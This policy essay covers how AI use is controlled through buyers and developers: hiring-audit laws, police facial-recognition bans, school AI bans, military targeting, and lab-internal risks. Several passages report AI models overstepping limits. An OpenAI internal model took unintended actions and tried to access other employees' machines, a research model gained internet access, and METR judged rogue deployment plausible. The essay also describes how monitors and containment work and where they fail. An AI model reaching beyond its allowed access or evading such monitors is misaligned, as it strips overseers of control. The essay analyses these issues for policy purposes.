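Even the employers that did publish got little scrutiny. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same 32, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

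Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using AI hiring tools altogether because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. That reduces demand but doesn't necessarily reduce discrimination, because the people who replace the software have their own biases and nobody audits them.

Illinois has a more direct rule. Since January 2026, it has prohibited employers from using AI in a way that discriminates and required them to give notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Publishing its bias doesn't exempt an employer from the ban, but a rejected applicant still has to discover and prove the discrimination.

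### Police forces that borrow a search

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traces the ban to a 2014 error by a different technology, a licence-plate reader that wrongly identified Denise Green's Lexus as stolen. Six officers then forced her to her knees at gunpoint.

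Five years after the ban, *The Washington Post* reported that San Francisco officers had been asking other agencies to run searches for them. Biometric Update reported at least five such searches, some by a regional intelligence centre and others by police in neighbouring Daly City, none of which produced a match. In Austin, Texas, which has a similar ban, police asked a neighbouring department for help at least 13 times from 2020, and the searches led to several arrests, according to FindBiometrics. The officers apparently acted without official approval. San Francisco's police department said it had faced no consequences from the city.

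These numbers are small. By 2023 American police had run nearly a million searches on Clearview AI alone, so the bans may have prevented far more searches than officers outsourced. But the numbers include only requests that left a record and that reporters found. San Francisco's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, said, "Police are using it but not saying they are using it."

A police force banned from using facial recognition can still ask someone else to run a search. A city could reduce the temptation by refusing to act on a match from any source, and courts could go further by excluding the evidence. A ban also doesn't end cases that involved past searches. Milwaukee's police no longer use facial recognition, but such cases are still in the courts, as Blake (2026) reports in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers*.

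Licence-plate readers have since caused similar problems. In 2026 San Francisco tightened its rules on cameras from the company Flock Safety after similar rules had failed to prevent questionable searches, according to Sturm's *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’* (2026). Elsewhere, local officers ran searches for federal agencies that were not allowed direct access. Techdirt's *Cops Continue To Prove They Can’t Be Trusted With Surveillance Tech* (2026), a highly critical commentary, says dozens of cities are getting rid of the cameras. Removing cameras is a stronger measure than restricting searches because a city that collects no records has none to share, although cameras in neighbouring towns can still record its residents.

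### Schools and children

On 2 September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted pupils' use of generative AI:

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils covered | Nearly 600,000, up to 8th grade (about age 14) | About 378,000, in all grades |
| Duration | One school year | One year |
| Main method | Removing AI from school software and relying on staff to comply | Software that blocks AI tools on the district's laptops and tablets |

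New York's version has several exceptions. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons. According to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), up to 50,000 high school pupils can join supervised trials, one of which limits them to 15 minutes a week with a reading tool. The city banned companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, in every grade.

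A school district is a powerful buyer. New York said it would drop 38 programs or disable their AI features, and it could do this without passing a law or finding anyone who had broken a rule. But software companies often add AI to existing products in routine updates, and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that pupils might have access to more AI tools than the city knew about. *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026) reports that he told vendors they "absolutely must" disclose such changes. The head of the teachers' union, Michael Mulgrew, wanted more supply-side control, with the city dealing with the problem "at the source" so that teachers would not have to inspect software themselves.

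Evidence on compliance is anecdotal. A month into the ban, pupils complained that staff were using AI for slides, quizzes and a large poster of one school's mascot. The poster was taken down after pupils signed a protest note. In Gould's *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms* (2026), one pupil called the captions on a teacher's health slides "genuine gibberish". These uses by staff seem to have been within the rules, which cover only pupils.

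The Los Angeles block is easier to check, because anyone with a school laptop can test it. The LA Local's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026) reports that it covers only devices the district issues, so pupils can still use AI on a phone or home computer. New York's teachers already say that AI use in homework is widespread but hard to prove. Software meant to detect it can wrongly flag honest pupils' work.

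Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in its schools in December 2022, and New York blocked it a month later. By May 2023 New York's chancellor was ready to embrace it, and by August Los Angeles was considering a looser policy (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). The new bans may last longer because organised groups of parents and teachers fought for them. In New York, these groups had already persuaded the city to withdraw a more permissive draft.

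Outside school, keeping children away from companion chatbots is mostly up to the companies that run them. Texas's SCOPE Act, for example, requires a parent's consent before a minor can open an account with an online service it covers. Curl and Rozenshtein see age verification as the weak point of laws like this, because a child can enter a false date of birth. A companion chatbot company with a known address has more reason to check ages properly than most nudification sites do. A mother who blames a chatbot for her son's suicide has sued Character.AI, one of the best-known companion chatbot companies.

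### When the buyer writes the rules

When a government agency buys AI, the government regulates itself. In September 2026 state auditors found that New York City relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used, and that some risk assessments were voluntary, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). State auditors could examine the city's practices, but fewer outsiders can demand to see an army's records, and much of what an army does is secret. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

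Armed forces sometimes restrict their own use of AI. In 2023 the US Space Force temporarily banned generative AI because of security concerns. The ban served the force's interests because its own secrets were at risk.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a much harder case. Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the American company Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir replied there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

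The pace of the strikes doesn't establish whether people checked each target. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but if 100 people each worked a 12-hour shift, they could have spent over an hour on each target. To know what happened, an investigator would need the records of who reviewed the Minab target and what the system showed them. The Pentagon has those records, but it had not published its findings by 26 November.

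The suppliers may not know either. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

A purchasing rule might have required a human to check the age of the intelligence behind each target, and Palantir could have built the system to require that check. But the Pentagon would have had to write the rule, accept slower strikes in wartime and punish its own officers for skipping the check. It could also have waived the rule on the first day of the war. Purchasing rules therefore bind an army only as far as its government wants, unless a legislature or court can enforce them.

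### Contracts, insurance and boycotts

A large buyer can also use its spending to change what developers do. New York's schools chose AI tools for their high school trials partly on safety and data privacy, which gives other companies a reason to meet the same standards. The district had also paused software purchases over the summer. These steps changed what some vendors could sell to the city, but no one has yet measured whether any developer changed its product for other customers.

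The same power can push developers the other way. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 as a flashpoint over AI surveillance. If a developer restricts surveillance and a government wants more of it, the government can buy from a less scrupulous competitor.

Insurers could put steadier pressure on buyers. Suppose a hospital uses AI to help read scans and faces a 1% chance each year of a $5 million claim for a missed cancer. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, and the insurer will charge at least that. If a second reading by a doctor cuts the chance to 0.2%, the expected loss falls to $10,000, so the hospital has a reason to pay for the second reading if it costs less than $40,000 a year.

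Insurance works as a control only if victims can sue and the insurer can estimate the risk. Many AI systems have too few past claims for such an estimate, so an insurer may exclude AI from the policy. Curl and Rozenshtein list compulsory insurance for developers as a proposal and give "actuarial uncertainty" as its main limitation. Insurance would also do nothing about Maven, because a government can pay for its own mistakes and often has legal immunity.

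Boycotts by ordinary customers don't require a law. Suppose a developer has 50 million subscribers who each pay $240 a year, and some of them object to a military contract worth $200 million a year. If more than about 833,000 subscribers (1.7%) cancelled, the developer would lose more than the contract is worth, ignoring the cost of serving the subscribers and the military. That is a realistic target for a popular campaign, but people who cancel would have to stay away. Most would probably switch to a rival, so the developer might change its policy without total AI use falling.

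Some cities are dropping Flock's cameras, which is also a kind of boycott, and a city's contract is worth far more than one subscription. But even if Flock's sales fell, that would not show that police elsewhere had become more careful.

### Visible buyers, outside checks and motives

Controls on lawful buyers seem to work best when outsiders can see who is using the system, when somebody other than the buyer can check how, and when the buyer does not profit from the harmful use. The cases differ most on the last two:

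| Buyer | Who could check | What the buyer gains from the use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City employers | The city, mostly after a complaint | Cheaper hiring | 18 of 391 had posted an audit |
| Police in San Francisco and Austin | Reporters, years later | Leads in criminal cases | At least 18 searches through other agencies |
| Los Angeles schools | Anyone with a school laptop | Little, since parents wanted the ban | AI tools blocked on school devices, use at home unknown |
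| US military in Iran | Mainly the Pentagon itself | Faster strikes | No published findings by late November |

Even the Los Angeles ban is only a partial success. It is three months old and has caused the district few problems so far. If test scores fell or parents came to oppose the ban, the district would have a motive to loosen it, as it began to do in 2023.

Given these conditions, a city could strengthen a weak law by making every large employer declare which hiring tools it uses, including those it considers exempt, so that inspectors would know where to look. It could also collect the audits in one public register. Employers would still have a motive to save money, but they would find it harder to hide a biased tool.

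New York City may soon be a test of how much an outside check can do alone. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the city's enforcement agency has more money and staff and a new research division, and its commissioner, Sam Levine, a former senior federal consumer protection official, has made algorithmic decisions a priority. If many more employers publish audits while the hiring law stays the same, poor enforcement was probably the main problem. If they don't, the more likely explanation is that the law lets employers decide whether it applies to them.

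## Harms that arise before anything is sold

A model can do damage while its developer is still the only one using it. Developers let models write and run programs during training, and a model may take actions nobody asked for. A thief may copy the model's weights. If AI does much of the work of building better AI, dangerous abilities may also develop faster than anyone can build safeguards.

Controls on customers can do almost nothing about harms that arise before a sale, because there is no account to ban or purchase to regulate. Someone who steals the weights never goes through an identity check and can then alter the model as freely as a published one. A rule that treated the developer as the first user of its own model would still be a supply-side control.

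Limits on release don't solve the problem either. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The delay protected customers, but OpenAI still had the model.

The leading companies all have models stronger than the ones they sell. METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. In its *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that AI agents at these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people knowing. This conclusion does not mean that any agents did so.

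Internal use can also reveal faults that tests miss. OpenAI withdrew one model from its own staff after the model took actions the company had not intended. Engineers then replayed some of those situations with better monitoring, which caught considerably more of the bad actions. In one case that the monitoring still missed, the model had tried, for no good reason, to get into other employees' machines and failed. A ban on internal use would have prevented these actions, but OpenAI might then have found the fault only after release.

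### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to a security incident involving the model-hosting website Hugging Face and to early signs that a coming model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks.

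OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they should pause the work. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to monitor less.

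These changes did not prevent another incident. In September a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the arrangements that followed:

- Frontier training runs without live internet access.
- OpenAI's strongest models continually look for weaknesses in the containment.
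- A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- A model has to pass a review before staff may use it, and another before release.

The 35-second limit for stopping work starts only when somebody gives the order, and under the August arrangements an hour could pass before that. Work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. This removes the wait for a human decision but depends on the monitoring detecting the access.

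OpenAI also wants developers to write a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that a training run is safe enough to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI companies will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge unpredictably. A simpler weakness is that the company writing the safety case also decides whether it is good enough, and every day of delay costs it money.

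The pauses show that a supplier can interrupt dangerous work within days. Customers could not have done so because they did not have the model and learned about the incident from OpenAI.

### Research that speeds itself up

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes recursive self-improvement, a possible end point at which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but AI already does a growing share of the company's research.

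METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much difference this makes. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing and staff numbers. Its main conclusion was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The figure depends on how one measures progress. METR mainly used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the results:

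| Calculation | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in computing doesn't explain it, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year. He adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

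Outsiders cannot check the most important part of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair concern, because publishing a faster way to do research would make the race between developers worse. But the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR, which took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

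Customers would have had the impression that AI was speeding up research less than internal evidence suggested. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. Released models also suggest a smaller speed-up. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9.

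Faster AI development leaves less time for safety work. Suppose a company needs six months to build and test a safeguard. If the pace doubles, its models will advance as much in those six months as they used to in a year, so the safeguard may be out of date when it is ready. Safety work could speed up too, and OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon. But this helps only if people can trust the models doing it.

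METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress.

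Anthropic's first responses have been modest. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's behaviour (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. If it finished four such models a year, the waits would total 56 days. Researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, so they lose only the extra help the new one would have given.

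### Cutting off the money

The best reply from supporters of demand-side control is that this research has to be paid for, and companies train expensive models because they expect to sell them. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a cycle in which more revenue buys more compute, which keeps progress going. The cycle would slow if customers left, investors withheld money or insurers refused cover, and they could do this without access to the laboratory.

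The argument is right about where the money comes from, but customers would find it hard to act on while Anthropic's revenue is growing so fast. That revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). A boycott that removed half of it would have left $8.5 billion, which is more than the roughly $4.7 billion that the article's growth rates imply for the first quarter, when Anthropic was already one of the leading developers. Growth has slowed to 47% a quarter, but even at that rate the company would recover from a 10% loss of revenue in less than four weeks.

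Investors have more power because Anthropic's sales do not cover its costs. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and has about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Anthropic will have to grow very quickly or raise much more money, and investors could insist on better safeguards before providing it.

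The commitments can also make a company less cautious. A developer that owes so much has a strong reason to finish its next model early, and most investors in a fast-growing company want it to keep growing. If cash ran short, the developer might cut spending on monitoring before it cut spending on training.

Losing customers might even speed up research for a while, because lower revenue reduces what a company can buy later but doesn't take away the chips it already has. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. If many existing subscribers had left that month, OpenAI could have given their share of the chips to its researchers.

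Investors and insurers would also need to know which companies are taking risks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and verify such figures. An insurer could demand the same access as a condition of cover. Pressure from investors and insurers might improve a developer's safeguards over a year or two, but would be much too slow to stop a training run that has already gone wrong.

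### A shared limit and how to measure it

A developer that slows down alone may lose ground to one that doesn't. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, therefore proposed that the leading companies agree on common limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more able than people) becomes relative to people.

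The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

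Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training:

Loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to each token that actually came next)

Perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. For example, companies might promise not to train a model with a perplexity below 4 on an agreed set of texts until they could reliably monitor it.

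A perplexity limit covers a model however efficiently its developer trained it, whereas the compute thresholds in state law become weaker as developers learn to do more with fewer operations. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks perplexity is much better than compute alone for this reason, but is unsure that it is exactly the right metric.

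Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) raises three objections.

Perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable, including the coding and scientific problem-solving skills that models learn through reinforcement learning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer.

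Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. For example, a developer might leave out training data that resembles the test texts, so that its model scores worse on the test than on other material.

His third objection is that a limit would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning. This is the same kind of substitution as Nvidia designing chips to fall just outside the export rules. A developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and add more ability afterwards. It would then rely more on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that OpenAI paused in August because of safety concerns.

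These are objections to using perplexity alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed combining it with other measurements. Tests of dangerous abilities after reinforcement learning would answer the first objection, but they would not prevent gaming, which only an outsider with access to the model and its training data could reliably detect.

### Restraint that resembles a cartel

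Competitors who agree to produce less usually do so to make money. Suppose several firms together sell 100 units at $10 each, and the price elasticity of demand is −0.5. If they cut output by 10%, the price rises by about 20%, and revenue rises from $1,000 to $1,080 while costs fall. American antitrust law is therefore very strict about agreements between competitors to restrict output.

A safety limit could have a similar effect on buyers. Customers would wait longer for better models, and each developer could spend less to keep up with its rivals. Good intentions are not a reliable legal defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court ruled that competitors cannot justify such an agreement by claiming that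 competition is dangerous.

The law is more tolerant of some other kinds of cooperation. Companies in many industries agree on safety tests and warn each other about security flaws, which leaves them free to compete on their products. Agreeing to limit how capable a model may be is legally riskier because it restricts the quality of the product itself. Monitoring is also difficult because a safety agreement works only if each company can see that the others are keeping to it, and cartels rely on the same kind of monitoring.

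On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development was an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). A week earlier, Siddiqui had reported that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals.

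Statements in favour of a slowdown are weak evidence of a cartel, since companies may reach the same opinion separately and act on it. But the November proposal openly calls for competitors to agree. Pachocki's version carries less legal risk because each company would adopt the limits individually, though it also gives each company less assurance that the others will follow.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which discussions they consider lawful, without giving companies permission to protect their profits. However,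 guidance would not stop private lawsuits like the subscribers', because a court can disagree with a regulator.

The government could also set the limit itself. A developer that obeys a legal limit isn't making a deal with its competitors, and the limit would bind companies that had never agreed to it. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter, reports that about 1,300 employees of leading Western AI companies, including senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have asked the United States to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An American law alone would restrain these companies but leave developers in China free to continue.
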